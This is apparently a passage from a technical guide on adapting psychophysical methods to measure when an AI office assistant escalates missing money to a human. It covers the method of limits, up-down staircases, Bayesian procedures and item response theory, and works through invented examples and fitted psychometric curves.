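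### Curves that go down and up again

Several of the eight models had non-monotonic curves, with the escalation rate rising at some point as the stated accuracy rose. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju suggest that the models respond to something besides accuracy, or that their escalations are noisy. Sampling noise can explain only small increases. With 250 cases at each of two levels, a difference of more than about nine percentage points would be unusual if the true rates were equal.

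The design makes the first explanation quite likely. Each accuracy figure was tied to a particular kind of case, so a loan with a stated accuracy of 91% also had a different applicant from one with 70%. A model might well escalate more for an applicant with a poor credit score, whatever the stated accuracy. Repeating the same cases with different accuracy figures would separate the two effects, but it would mean giving the model some false figures.

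A curve that crosses 50% three times has three candidates for the threshold, but fitting a line gives only one number, without any warning. Chopin and colleagues simulated observers whose performance rose and then fell, as human depth perception does when the two eyes' images differ too much. Every method that assumed a curve that only rises failed, including constant stimuli, with median errors above 4,000%. Fixed levels therefore help only if someone looks at the plot before fitting a curve.

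A more flexible curve can produce a threshold where none exists. When Chopin and colleagues used a curve that allowed for a fall, the errors shrank to below 5%, but constant stimuli then gave a normal-looking threshold for more than half of the simulated observers who were answering at random. The better adaptive methods did so for at most about 4%. For a language model, the simplest precaution is to add trials at the levels around the dip. If the dip persists, the tester should report the rate at each level rather than a single threshold.

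### Changing the threshold

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju also tried to move two models toward the 75% threshold. They told each model that a wrong answer is four times as bad as escalating, let it reason at greater length, or did both, and counted how often it made the better choice under that ratio.

| Condition | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Cost stated | 63.9% | 75.8% |
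| More reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Both | 78.8% | 87.1% |

Qwen needed both, because with more reasoning alone its predictions improved but it escalated less, and the two changes canceled out. GPT-5-mini gained from either one, perhaps because even its lowest setting involves some reasoning. These percentages are overall scores rather than thresholds, so they don't show whether a model escalated too much or too little.

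Fine-tuning worked best. The researchers trained Qwen3.5-9B on worked answers showing how to take the accuracy from the prompt, calculate the expected cost of acting, and compare it with the cost of escalating. The trained model made the right choice at least 98% of the time on every task and wording, including film recommendations, which were not in its training data. Its psychometric function must therefore be close to a vertical step at the accuracy where the expected cost of acting equals the stated cost of escalating.

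But the model had learned to calculate with a number it was given. When the researchers removed the accuracy statement, it made up a figure, usually between 75% and 85%, and calculated correctly from that. At R = 4, where the right choice depends on the exact figure, it chose correctly only 48% to 68% of the time. An office assistant trained this way would become excellent at applying a rule about missing money but no better at judging whether money was missing.

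### The method of limits

The method of limits, Fechner's other fixed procedure, needs far fewer trials. A rising series starts with a trivial case and raises the severity in steps until the model escalates. A falling series starts with a grave case and lowers the severity until the model doesn't escalate. The estimate is the midpoint between the last two levels. Soranzo and Grassi (2014), in *PSYCHOACOUSTICS*, call it the fastest method when the tester chooses a good starting level and good step sizes, but say that researchers now rarely use it because chance responses affect it so much.

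The problem appears if we test the invented assistant with a rising series that goes from x = 1 (10 dollars) toward x = 5 (100,000 dollars) in steps of 0.5. The assistant has no memory of earlier trials, so its chance of escalating at each level depends only on the amount.

| Missing money | Severity x | Chance of escalation | Share of rising series that stop here | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
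| $10 | 1 | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.75 |
| $32 | 1.5 | 0.7% | 0.7% | 1.25 |
| $100 | 2 | 3.4% | 3.4% | 1.75 |
| $316 | 2.5 | 15.9% | 15.2% | 2.25 |
| $1,000 | 3 | 50.0% | 40.3% | 2.75 |
| $3,162 | 3.5 | 84.1% | 33.9% | 3.25 |
| $10,000 | 4 | 96.6% | 6.2% | 3.75 |
| $31,623 | 4.5 | 99.3% | 0.2% | 4.25 |

(A series that stops on its very first trial has no earlier level, so its estimate is half a step below the start.)

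The average estimate is 2.86, or about 730 dollars, although the true threshold is 3. A rising series starts at the low levels, and a chance escalation at any of them ends it. About a fifth of the series end before reaching 1,000 dollars, with no later trials to correct the error. A falling series can likewise be ended too early by a chance failure to escalate, and its estimates average 3.14, or about 1,375 dollars.

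Finer steps make this worse because they add more opportunities to stop early. With steps of 0.1, the same assistant averages about 2.48 on rising series and 3.52 on falling ones, or 300 and 3,300 dollars. A tester who chose finer steps for precision would have widened the gap from twofold to elevenfold. Herrick (1968), in *Relationships Among Assumptions of the Method of Limits*, derived that for any symmetrical curve, rising series give thresholds that are too low, falling series give thresholds that are too high, and larger steps bring the two closer together. The average of the two equals the threshold from constant stimuli.

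Averaging the rising and falling series corrects the error only if the symmetry holds. Suppose the invented assistant has a floor rate of 0.1, which puts its true 50% point at about 860 dollars. Rising series now stop early much more often and average about 225 dollars, while falling series average about 1,180. The midpoint on the log scale is about 515 dollars, well below the true value.

The method of limits is still useful for a pilot. A rising series on this ladder takes about five trials, and a few series in each direction will show roughly where to put the levels for constant stimuli. Haarlem, O'Connell and colleagues (2024), in *The speed of sight*, used it this way with 88 people, asking them when a flickering light looked steady. They took the higher of each person's rising and falling estimates, then tested ten flicker rates around it, five times each, in random order. The other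 way to save trials is to reverse direction after the first change in response and keep going, which turns the method of limits into a staircase.

### Habituation and anticipation

People also introduce two kinds of error. Habituation is the tendency to keep giving the same answer, which makes rising estimates too high and falling ones too low. Anticipation, also called expectation, is the tendency to switch answers early because they expect a change, and it has the opposite effect. Tan and Pizlo (2005), in *Classical Psychophysical Methods*, recommend random order to remedy both.

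Sources differ on which error is larger. According to MIT's *Lab 2* (2004), a handout for a hearing course, rising thresholds are generally higher, as habituation would predict. In the 1950s, Cotton and Verplanck tested six men with faint lights and found lower thresholds when every series rose (*The Dependence of Frequencies of Seeing on Procedural Variables*). Haarlem and colleagues also got a lower average from rising series, 46.8 flashes per second against 49.7 from falling ones.

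The memoryless assistant has no expectations, yet its threshold is lower in rising series than in falling ones, a result psychologists used to attribute to anticipation. Herrick (1969), in *Psychophysical Methodology*, pointed out that probability alone puts falling thresholds above rising ones, so the usual test for anticipation and habituation was wrong. A fair test compares the observed gap with the gap that chance predicts. By that standard, the MIT pattern is stronger evidence of habituation than it seems, because habituation has to outweigh the stopping bias to make rising thresholds higher.

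Neither error should occur when each trial is a fresh conversation, because the model has no access to earlier trials and so cannot repeat its last answer or expect a change. The stopping bias remains, since it doesn't depend on memory. The tester can therefore check for carryover by using the escalation rates from constant stimuli to calculate the expected rising and falling averages, as in the table above, and comparing these with the averages from real series. If the gap between the rising and falling averages is clearly different in the real series, something has probably carried over from one trial to the next.

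With an agent, that can happen even when every conversation is new. The office assistant might open the sent-mail folder and find yesterday's report about the same travel account, or see a file named "case 7 of 9". The tester therefore has to reset the mailbox and files, as well as the conversation, before each trial. When severity rises or falls within a single conversation, habituation and anticipation become possible again, and the effect of the order of the cases is itself worth measuring.

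## Running an adaptive staircase

A staircase makes the next case less serious if the model escalates and more serious if it doesn't. Severity therefore moves toward the threshold from any starting point and then stays nearby, where trials are most informative about the threshold.

### The simple up-down procedure

1. Start at a level where the model will almost certainly escalate.
2. Choose a step size, such as 0.5 on a log scale of money.
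3. Run one trial in a fresh conversation. Lower the severity by one step if the model escalates, and raise it by one step if it doesn't.
4. Note each reversal, which is a trial at which the staircase changes direction.
5. Stop after six to eight reversals, and average the severities of an even number of them.

If a trial crashes, the tester should run the same level again rather than count it as a non-escalation.

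Here is an invented record for the office assistant, with a step of 0.5. E means the assistant escalated, N means it did not, and R marks a reversal.

| Trial | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severity | 4.5 | 4.0 | 3.5 | 3.0 | 2.5 | 3.0 | 3.5 | 3.0 | 2.5 | 3.0 | 2.5 | 3.0 | 3.5 |
| Response | E | E | E | E | N | N | E | E | N | E | N | N | E |
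| Reversal | | | | | R | | R | | R | R | R | | R |

The estimate is

(2.5 + 3.5 + 2.5 + 3.0 + 2.5 + 3.5) / 6 = 2.92

or about 830 dollars, after 13 trials. The true threshold is 1,000 dollars. The number of reversals should be even because low and high turning points alternate. The first five reversals include one more low point than high points, and they average 2.8, or only 630 dollars.

Levitt reports that in tests of fewer than 30 trials, averaging turning points was more efficient than fitting a curve by maximum likelihood (choosing the curve that makes the observed responses most probable). This holds only if the true curve is fairly symmetrical around its midpoint.

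The staircase is efficient because it concentrates trials near the threshold. Once it has settled, about 92% of the invented assistant's trials fall at 316, 1,000 or 3,162 dollars, compared with a third in a sweep that divides its trials equally among nine levels from 10 to 100,000 dollars. The information a trial gives about the threshold is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the probability of escalation at that trial's level, and is greatest at p = 0.5. By that measure, an average trial in the settled staircase gives about 2.6 times as much information as one in the sweep, and about 70% as much as a trial exactly at the threshold. The second figure agrees with Levitt's estimate that a well-designed staircase comes within about 30% of the best possible precision.

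### Rules that settle at other points

The simple rule settles where a step up and a step down are equally likely, so p = 1 − p and p = 0.5. Many experiments on human perception need a higher target. In a common design, the subject says which of two intervals contained a faint tone, and guessing is right half the time. A simple staircase then concentrates its trials at levels where the subject is guessing, as happened in the study *Effects of motion cueing on longitudinal acceleration perception in a driving simulator*.

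One remedy is to require two positive responses in a row before lowering the level, while a single negative response still raises it. The chance of two escalations in a row is p², so this staircase settles where

p² = 0.5, which gives p = 0.707

Inverting the logistic curve gives the matching severity, x = a + b × ln(p/(1 − p)). For the invented assistant, that is 3 + 0.3 × ln(0.707/0.293) = 3.26, or about 1,840 dollars. Longer sequences raise the target probability, and reversing the rule lowers it below 50%.

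| Lower severity after | Raise severity after | Settles at p | For the invented assistant | Trials per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 escalation | 1 non-escalation | 50% | $1,000 | 1.00 |
| 2 escalations in a row | 1 non-escalation | 70.7% | $1,840 | 1.71 |
| 3 in a row | 1 non-escalation | 79.4% | $2,540 | 2.42 |
| 4 in a row | 1 non-escalation | 84.1% | $3,160 | 3.14 |
| 1 escalation | 2 non-escalations in a row | 29.3% | $540 | 1.71 |

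If one study used the first rule and another used the second, they would therefore report thresholds of $1,000 and $1,840 for the same assistant. A reader who missed the difference in method might conclude that an update had made the assistant almost twice as tolerant of missing money. Any report of a staircase threshold should give the probability that its rule targets.

Kaernbach (1991), in *Simple adaptive testing with the weighted up-down method*, proposed a simpler way to reach any target, which is to make the steps up and down different sizes. The staircase settles where the average movement is zero. A step up happens with probability 1 − p and a step down with probability p, so

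(1 − p) × step up = p × step down

step up / step down = p / (1 − p)

For a 75% target the ratio is 3, so the tester might lower severity by 0.2 after each escalation and raise it by 0.6 after each non-escalation. For the invented assistant, the staircase would settle at about 2,140 dollars. The paper's equation reverses the two steps, but its worked rule is correct. In simulations with 10,000 staircases per condition, the weighted rule needed about 10% fewer trials than the two-in-a-row rule for the same precision.

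Kaernbach also wrote that no rule based on sequences of responses could reach 75%. *Additional rules for the transformed up-down method in psychophysics* (Brown, 1996) gives one that does, but it uses six different response patterns and takes 2.56 trials per step, which is some support for using weighted steps instead.

An operator who wants to know when reports become dependable may well prefer a 90% target to a 50% one. Under the weighted rule, upward steps must then be nine times as large as downward ones. The 90% threshold for the invented assistant is about 4,560 dollars. Unequal steps require a scale with many levels, such as money. On a four-level clinical scale, a tester has to use equal steps.

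Two staircases with mirrored rules can also measure the spread, b. If one settles at the 29.3% point and the other at the 70.7% point, the distance between them is 1.76 times b. For the invented assistant, the two points are 0.53 apart, so b is 0.3. Levitt tried this on five listeners and compared it with a wider pair that targeted 15.9% and 84.1%. The wider pair took more trials per test (76 compared with 60), but its error variance was about 30% lower for the same number of trials.

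### What the method assumes

Levitt lists four assumptions that testers usually make:

1. The probability of a positive response rises steadily with the level, at least over the range tested.
2. The curve doesn't move or change shape during the test.
3. The curve has a particular mathematical form.
4. Each response is independent of earlier levels and responses.

A staircase needs only the first. The others make it easier to design an efficient test and analyze the results.

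A language model tested in fresh conversations meets the fourth assumption much better than a person does, because habituation and anticipation should not affect it. Levitt shows data from one human listener whose threshold for a tone was about one decibel lower after a "yes" than after a "no".

The second assumption also holds better in one respect, because a model doesn't get tired or improve with practice. But its provider can change it. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) lists several changes that can alter behavior under the same model name, including routing requests to a different provider and storing the model's weights at lower precision. A staircase follows a gradual shift, which appears as a trend in its reversals. In the invented record, successive pairs of reversals average 3.0, 2.75 and 3.0, with no trend. To detect a sudden change,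 the tester can run the same few cases before and after the staircase. Some disagreement between the two runs is normal, since Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that models accessed through a provider don't exactly reproduce their own answers.

Language models have no clear advantage on the other two assumptions. Dong and colleagues found that most of the models they could measure well jumped suddenly instead of following a smooth curve. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju found escalation rates that fell and then rose again, which violates the one assumption a staircase needs to work.

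A sudden jump in the escalation rate is easy to handle. If the model always escalates at 1,000 dollars and never at 316, a staircase with a step of 0.5 alternates between the two. Repeating the same prompts adds no information, so the tester should halve the step to narrow the gap.

### How a staircase fails

A staircase that runs long enough always produces a number, so the tester has to check the record as well as the average. The quickest check is to count the escalations at each level. In the invented record, the counts are 0 of 3 at $316, 3 of 5 at $1,000 and 3 of 3 at $3,162, which fits a threshold of about $830. If the escalation rate near the estimated threshold is far from the target, something has gone wrong.

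**Steps that are too large** make the estimate depend on the starting level. Suppose the tester starts the invented assistant at 4.5 and uses a step of 2. In 58% of runs, the staircase alternates between 4.5 and 2.5 until it has six reversals, and the estimate is 3.5, or 3,160 dollars. An assistant with a true threshold of 10,000 dollars would give the same record about half the time. The tester can recognize this problem by a regular alternation between two levels that are far apart.

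**Steps that are too small** bring back the bias of the method of limits. With a step of 0.1, a staircase that starts high makes its first reversal where a falling series would stop, at about 3,300 dollars on average for the invented assistant. It can easily make several more reversals before it reaches 1,000 dollars, with the later ones lower than the earlier ones.

When the best step size is uncertain, it is better to choose a step that is too large than one that is too small. For staircases whose steps shrink from trial to trial, Levitt reports that a first step twice the best size loses 25% of the efficiency, while one half the best size loses nearly all of it. The best first step is 0.5 divided by the slope of the curve at the threshold, or 0.6 for the invented assistant. A tester who doesn't know the slope can start with a large step, halve it after the third reversal, and average only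 the reversals that follow.

**Starting far from the threshold** mostly wastes trials. With a step of 0.5, each extra power of ten between the start and the threshold adds at least two trials. A bad start can also bias the estimate from a short test, so testers often discard the first reversals, as Kaernbach did with the first two in his simulations. Doing the same with the invented record changes the estimate from 830 to 750 dollars, so the tester should decide how many to discard before the run.

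**A staircase stuck at the end of the ladder** can produce a plausible threshold even when the model has none within the ladder's range. Reblitz-Richardson's model refused 17% of requests at each of the top two levels of a five-level ladder. A staircase on that ladder would spend most of its time at level 5 because it couldn't go higher. About one trial in six there would end in a refusal and send it down to level 4, where it would probably turn around again. After three such refusals, the tester would have six reversals averaging about 4.5, which looks like a threshold just below the top. The tester should end the run after several non-escalations in a row at the top level, then measure the rate at that level directly.

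**A non-monotonic curve** has more than one 50% point, and a staircase finds only some of them. Where the curve is rising, the staircase returns to the 50% point after any deviation. Where it is falling, the staircase moves away from the 50% point, because cases just above it mostly aren't escalated, which raises the severity further. If the rate rises through 50%, dips below it and rises again, the staircase can settle at the lowest or highest crossing, depending on where it starts. If the rate drops below 50% at high severities and stays there, a staircase that starts in that range climbs to the top of the ladder. Such curves aren't rare in people either. Chopin and colleagues mention a study of pitch perception that discarded 15% of its data from people with cochlear implants for this reason.

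Errors by the judge model do more damage in a staircase than in a fixed sweep, because each label determines the amount tested in the next trial. A judge that misses 40% of escalations would make the staircase settle at about 3,000 dollars instead of 1,000. Correcting the labels afterwards only partly helps, because few trials would be near the true threshold. The tester therefore has to check the judge's labels against human labels before the run.

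### Two staircases from opposite ends

The best protection against most of these failures is to run two staircases, one from near the top of the ladder and one from near the bottom, and to choose at random which one supplies the next trial. Suppose that the second staircase for the invented assistant starts at 1.5 and goes like this:

1.5N, 2.0N, 2.5N, 3.0E, 2.5N, 3.0N, 3.5E, 3.0N, 3.5E, 3.0E, 2.5N

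Its six reversals average 3.0. Together with the first staircase, that makes 2.96, or about 910 dollars, after 24 trials.

Any bias from the starting level pushes the two estimates in opposite directions, so averaging them tends to cancel it. If the estimates clearly disagree, the steps may be too small, or the curve may cross 50% more than once, with the staircases converging on different crossings.

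Randomly interleaving the two staircases spreads the effect of any change the provider makes over both, as shuffling does in a fixed sweep. Running them at the same time also does this, and halves the wait.

Levitt describes a variant that tests the independence assumption. The next trial comes from one staircase after a positive response and from the other after a negative one. If earlier trials don't influence later ones, the two staircases' estimates should differ only by chance. This would be a good test for an office assistant whose mailbox might still contain a report from an earlier trial, though the trials have to run one at a time.

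### Choosing levels with a statistical model

A simple staircase uses only the latest response or two to choose the next level. Other methods use every response so far. They start with a list of possible thresholds and a probability for each, update the probabilities after each trial, and use them to calculate the next level.

In a small invented example, the office assistant's threshold is 316, 1,000 or 3,162 dollars, each equally likely, and the tester knows that the spread is 0.3. The first trial is at 1,000 dollars, and the assistant escalates. The chance of escalation at that amount is 84% if the threshold is 316 dollars, 50% if it is 1,000 and 16% if it is 3,162. Multiplying these chances by the starting probabilities and rescaling the results to add up to 1 gives the second row of the table. The next trial is at the new average, 590 dollars, and the assistant doesn't escalate.

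| | Threshold $316 | Threshold $1,000 | Threshold $3,162 | Average (log scale) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before testing | 33% | 33% | 33% | $1,000 |
| After escalation at $1,000 | 56% | 33% | 11% | $590 |
| After no escalation at $590 | 33% | 47% | 20% | $860 |

Real programs do the same with a much finer list of possible thresholds. A method called ZEST uses the average, and Chopin and colleagues ran it with 348 possible thresholds.

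The best-known method of this kind is QUEST, which Watson and Pelli published in 1983. According to King-Smith (1994), each trial uses the threshold that is currently most likely, and the final estimate is the most likely threshold after the last trial. QUEST assumes a fixed shape for the curve and estimates only its position. *jsQUEST* is a JavaScript version for online experiments.

The psi method, which Kontsevich and Tyler introduced in 1999, estimates the threshold and the slope together. Before each trial it takes these steps:

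1. For every level it could test, it calculates the probability of each response.
2. It works out what the probabilities of all the threshold and slope combinations would be after each response.
3. It measures how uncertain each of those outcomes would leave the estimate, using entropy, which is low when a few combinations hold most of the probability.
4. It picks the level with the lowest expected entropy.

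The psi method can use trials to estimate the slope even when the tester cares only about the threshold. Palamedes Toolbox's *Psi or Psi-marginal adaptive method* describes a variant that lets the tester choose which parameters matter. It estimates the others, such as the lapse rate, only as far as this helps estimate the chosen ones. Watson's *QUEST+* similarly extends QUEST to slopes, lapse rates and responses with more than two categories. The extra response categories might suit a test that scores escalation, refusal and referral together.

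### How much more accurate these methods are

The more complex methods do better in simulations. *Small-sample characterization of stochastic approximation staircases in forced-choice adaptive threshold estimation* (2007) found that staircases with shrinking steps did better than ones with fixed steps, provided they started well above the threshold with a large first step. In *A comparison of fixed-step-size and Bayesian staircases for sensory threshold estimation* (2007), Bayesian staircases, which update probabilities as in the table above, always gave less variable estimates than fixed-step staircases for the same number of trials.

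When the same study tested real people, however, the two kinds of staircase were equally efficient, and neither became more consistent with more trials in the way the simulations predicted. The study recommended running 18 to 30 reversals of a plain three-in-a-row staircase, far more than the usual six to eight. With the simple rule, about two in three of the invented assistant's trials are reversals once the staircase settles, so 18 to 30 reversals would take roughly 30 to 50 trials.

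A language model tested in fresh conversations may resemble the simulated observers more than the real ones, because it doesn't tire or remember earlier trials. That would favor the Bayesian methods. But those methods assume a particular shape of curve, and a model whose curve jumps or dips doesn't fit it. There is little evidence for either choice until someone compares them on language models.

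Chopin and colleagues compared ZEST and several versions of psi with constant stimuli. Among the adaptive methods, psi-marginal and a version of it that also adjusts the range it searches did best. With 60 trials, both were about as precise as the original psi with 120. The comparison somewhat disadvantaged constant stimuli, which had to cover a 3,000-fold range with nine levels. It also did not include up-down staircases, so the large differences it found don't show how much a tester would gain by replacing a staircase with psi.

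Their results on falling curves and random answers may matter more for language models. With 120 trials, the two best methods lost nothing by allowing for a falling curve when the observer's curve only rose. But with the same allowance, the original psi reported a measurable threshold for more than a fifth of the observers who answered at random. Psi-marginal did so for only about 0.15% with 120 trials.

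For a first staircase on a language model, the simple rule is probably the best choice because it makes the fewest assumptions and anyone can check the record by eye. Psi-marginal is worth the extra work when trials are expensive and earlier tests have shown the shape of the curve.

### Adaptive testing with item response theory

Researchers already use adaptive testing on language models, mostly to make benchmarks cheaper. They rely on item response theory, a set of methods from educational testing. Its basic model gives the probability that a test-taker answers a question correctly:

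P = 1 / (1 + exp(−k(θ − d)))

Here θ is the test-taker's ability, d is the question's difficulty and k is its discrimination, or how sharply it separates stronger from weaker test-takers. The formula is the logistic curve again, with 1/k as the spread. The information a question gives about ability is k²P(1 − P). If all questions have the same k, the best next question is the one the test-taker has a 50% chance of getting right. A simple staircase also puts its trials at this 50% point.

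Li, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation*, built a system called ATLAS on this idea:

1. From the answers of more than 3,000 models, it estimates each question's difficulty, discrimination and chance of a lucky guess.
2. It assumes that a new model has average ability and asks a question of about that difficulty.
3. It updates the estimate of ability, finds the five most informative questions left, and asks one of them at random.
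4. It stops when the standard error is small enough, after at least 30 questions and at most 500.

On HellaSwag, a 5,600-question test of common sense, ATLAS used 41 questions on average. Its estimates of ability had a mean error of 0.157, compared with 0.240 for 100 random questions. When Li and colleagues converted ability back into the percentage of correct answers, the gap was much smaller, with errors of 2.0 percentage points for ATLAS and 2.4 for the random questions. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods, 100 random questions were slightly more accurate than ATLAS with 48. So compared with a random sample, ATLAS cuts the number of questions by closer to half than to the 99% it cuts from the full test.

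Other projects have found similar gains. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) reports that adaptive selection made scores vary less from one measurement to the next, though the advantage shrank as the number of questions grew. In *Reliable and Efficient Amortized Model-Based Evaluation*, Truong, Tu and colleagues estimated the difficulty of over 78,000 questions from the answers of 183 models, then added adaptive testing to HELM, a widely used evaluation framework.

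Two studies from 2026 applied the method to safety benchmarks, including tests of refusal. In *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026) needed only 6 of the 5,694 prompts in AIR-Bench 2024 to rank models with a rank correlation of 0.91 to the full benchmark. Random prompts did just as well as adaptively chosen ones on HarmBench and better on SafetyBench, where they reached a correlation of 0.9 with about 556 questions, while the adaptive method had not reached it with 3,000.

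Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tested up to 192 models on eight benchmarks. With about ten prompts, adaptive selection estimated scores on three refusal benchmarks with 18% to 34% less error than random selection. With 50 prompts, random selection was as good or better on five of the eight benchmarks. Adaptive selection thus helps most when testers can run very few prompts, and it may be unnecessary when they can run 50.

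These systems place a model relative to other models on a scale without units. An ability of 1.2 can't be converted into dollars, so none of them measures an escalation threshold. They also estimate a prompt's difficulty from how other models responded to it. If many models overreact to the word "stolen", a case containing it will be misplaced on a scale meant to measure severity. With a ladder in dollars, the tester already knows the severity of every case and doesn't need to estimate it.

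Calibration also takes a lot of resources. *Confident Rankings with Fewer Items* (Balkır, Pernthaller and colleagues, 2026) extended adaptive testing to scores on a continuous scale, including scores from judge models. The method used only 2% of the items for each new model, but the savings made up for calibration only after about 70 model evaluations, and few companies will test that many models on their own escalation ladder.

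Their stopping rule would be useful without any calibration. It stops testing two models once it is confident which one ranks higher, and spends the remaining trials on pairs that are still close. If two estimates have independent errors, the confidence that model 1 has the higher threshold is

Φ((x₁ − x₂) / √(s₁² + s₂²))

where x₁ and x₂ are the estimated thresholds, s₁ and s₂ are their standard errors, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Suppose two invented assistants have estimates of 4.0 and 3.0, with standard errors of 0.17. The difference is more than four times its standard error, so testing can stop. If the estimates were 3.2 and 3.0, the confidence would be only 80%, and both assistants would need more trials.

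### When a staircase is worth the wait

A staircase saves trials but has to run them one after another, so whether it is worth using depends on what each trial costs. When a trial is a long agent run, the savings can easily justify a few hours of waiting. Even 180 trials cost very little if each is a single short prompt, and a staircase then only makes the test slower.

A compromise is to adapt between blocks of trials, so that the trials within a block can run in parallel. King-Smith describes a method from 1981 that tests four levels in each block and uses the results to choose four new levels for the next. The table compares three plans that give roughly the same information about the invented assistant's threshold, assuming that each trial takes ten minutes and costs 5 dollars.

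| Plan | Trials | Time | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sweep: nine levels, 20 trials each | 180 | 10 minutes | $900 |
| Two blocks: nine levels, 5 trials each, then the best three, 17 trials each | 96 | 20 minutes | $480 |
| Six staircases in parallel, about 13 trials each | 78 | 2 hours 10 minutes | $390 |

The two-block plan gets most of the saving with hardly any of the delay, as long as the first block identifies the right three levels. Staircases save the most money, and their advantage grows with the width of the ladder because a wider sweep wastes more trials. If the tester already knows that the threshold lies between 100 and 10,000 dollars, a sweep can leave out the other levels. A staircase trial is then worth only about 1.5 sweep trials instead of 2.6, which is probably too small a gain to justify the wait for most tests.

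## Fitting the curve and stating the uncertainty

A sweep or a staircase records how many trials ran at each level and how many of them ended in escalation. Averaging the levels at which a staircase reverses gives a threshold, but it gives no spread and ignores many of the trials. Fitting a psychometric function uses every trial and gives a threshold, a spread and an estimate of how far chance could have moved them.

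### Maximum likelihood

Suppose a sweep of the invented office assistant gives these counts, with 20 trials at each of five levels. The last column comes from the fit described below.

| Missing money | Severity x | Escalations out of 20 | Expected from the fitted curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | 2 | 1 | 0.8 |
| $316 | 2.5 | 3 | 3.4 |
| $1,000 | 3 | 10 | 10.0 |
| $3,162 | 3.5 | 17 | 16.6 |
| $10,000 | 4 | 19 | 19.2 |

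Any choice of midpoint a and spread b gives an escalation probability P(x) at each level, and therefore a probability of getting these particular responses. That probability, treated as a function of a and b, is the likelihood. With k escalations in n trials at each level, its logarithm is

log L = sum over levels of [k × ln P(x) + (n − k) × ln(1 − P(x))]

A fitting program starts from a guess, adjusts a and b, and stops when no further change raises log L. Here it stops at a = 3.00 and b = 0.315, so the estimated threshold is 1,000 dollars. The data would be about 12 times less probable under a curve with the same spread and a midpoint of 3.2 (about 1,585 dollars) than under the best fit. They are only 4% less probable under the true curve, which has a spread of 0.3, so 100 trials are far too few to tell 0.315 from 0.3.

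### How much each trial contributes

Moving the threshold by a small amount changes the escalation probability at a level by that amount times p(1 − p)/b, which is the steepness of the curve there. Chance variation in a single response has variance p(1 − p). Squaring the steepness and dividing by the variance gives the information one trial provides about the threshold:

information about a = p(1 − p) / b²

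Responses vary most at 50%, which might suggest testing elsewhere, but the curve is also steepest there, and the steepness matters more. The spread is different. A trial at the threshold gives no information about it, because every logistic curve with that midpoint passes through 50% there, however steep it is. The formula for the spread has an extra factor:

information about b = p(1 − p) × (x − a)² / b⁴

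| Missing money | Information per trial about the threshold | Information per trial about the spread |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 2.78 | 0 |
| $316 or $3,162 | 1.48 | 4.12 |
| $100 or $10,000 | 0.37 | 4.11 |
| $10 or $100,000 | 0.01 | 0.63 |

The best places to measure the spread are where the model escalates about 8% and 92% of cases. For the invented assistant, whose true spread is 0.3, these are roughly 190 and 5,250 dollars.

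The standard error of the threshold is 1 divided by the square root of the total information. For the fit above, that is

1 / √(20 × (0.039 + 0.141 + 0.25 + 0.141 + 0.039) / 0.315²) = 0.09

The 95% interval is 3.00 ± 1.96 × 0.09 in log10 dollars, or about 665 to 1,500 dollars. The spread has a standard error of 0.058, so its 95% interval is 0.20 to 0.43.

After 100 trials, the interval still covers more than a factor of two, and halving the standard error would take 400 trials. Two assistants would each need about 1,000 trials for a 20% difference between their thresholds to reach 1.96 standard errors. This standard error covers only chance variation in the responses to one set of cases, so different wording could move the threshold further.

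If all 100 trials were at the threshold and the tester already knew the spread, the standard error would be only 0.06. Suppose the tester doesn't know the spread, and the assistant escalates 55 of 100 cases at 1,000 dollars. The threshold is about 870 dollars if the spread is 0.3 and about 630 dollars if it is 1, and the tester can't tell from these data which is correct.

Lopsided levels cause a milder version of this problem. With 20 trials at each of five levels from 1,000 to 100,000 dollars, the invented assistant's threshold has a standard error of 0.13, but a formula that treats the spread as known gives 0.10. McKee, Klein and Teller (1985) warned in *Statistical properties of forced-choice psychometric functions* that the simple formula can seriously understate the error when trials are few or off-center. In their simulations, even the better formula failed in small samples. They also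 calculated that tests in which a subject picks one of two options need about four times as many trials as yes-or-no tests for the same precision. Escalation is a yes-or-no response, so the tester needs the smaller number of trials.

### Choosing a family of curves

The logistic curve is a convention, and nobody has shown that language models follow it. The usual alternatives are the cumulative normal, which looks almost the same, and the Weibull:

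cumulative normal: P = Φ((x − a)/s)

Weibull: P = 1 − exp(−(D/α)^β)

Here s is a standard deviation and D is the amount in dollars rather than its logarithm. On the log scale the Weibull is lopsided, with a long lower tail and a quicker approach to 100%. These are the points at which each curve, fitted to the same 100 trials, reaches 10%, 50% and 90%:

| Curve | 10% | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
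| Logistic | $200 | $1,000 | $4,920 |
| Cumulative normal | $190 | $1,000 | $5,180 |
| Weibull | $130 | $1,240 | $5,210 |

The two symmetrical curves give the same 50% threshold, while the Weibull moves it by about one standard error. The data are only about 2.8 times less probable under the Weibull than under the logistic, which is too small a difference to rule the Weibull out. The Weibull curve reaches 63% at α, not 50%, so a tester who copied α from the program's output would wrongly report a threshold of about 1,920 dollars.

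In the second of two papers titled *The psychometric function*, Wichmann and Hill (2001) simulated how much the choice of curve family affects the width of a confidence interval. It accounted for about 0.1% of the variation in width at the curve's midpoint and 11% at the 20% point, where it had a larger effect than the choice of test levels. This is a good reason to report the 50% threshold unless an operator needs another one. Someone who needs a 10% or 90% threshold should fit two or three families and report the range. Extra trials near the target threshold also help, because they force every curve through roughly the same point there.

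### Floor and ceiling errors

A program can fix the floor rate g and the ceiling error l at zero or estimate them along with a and b. In the first of their two 2001 papers, Wichmann and Hill showed that a single lapse can ruin a fit when l is fixed at zero. Their hypothetical observer completed six blocks of 50 trials and missed only the last trial of the easiest block, because of a blink. That one error cut the fitted slope from 1.045 to 0.560 with l fixed at zero, but barely changed it, to 1.062, when l was free to vary.

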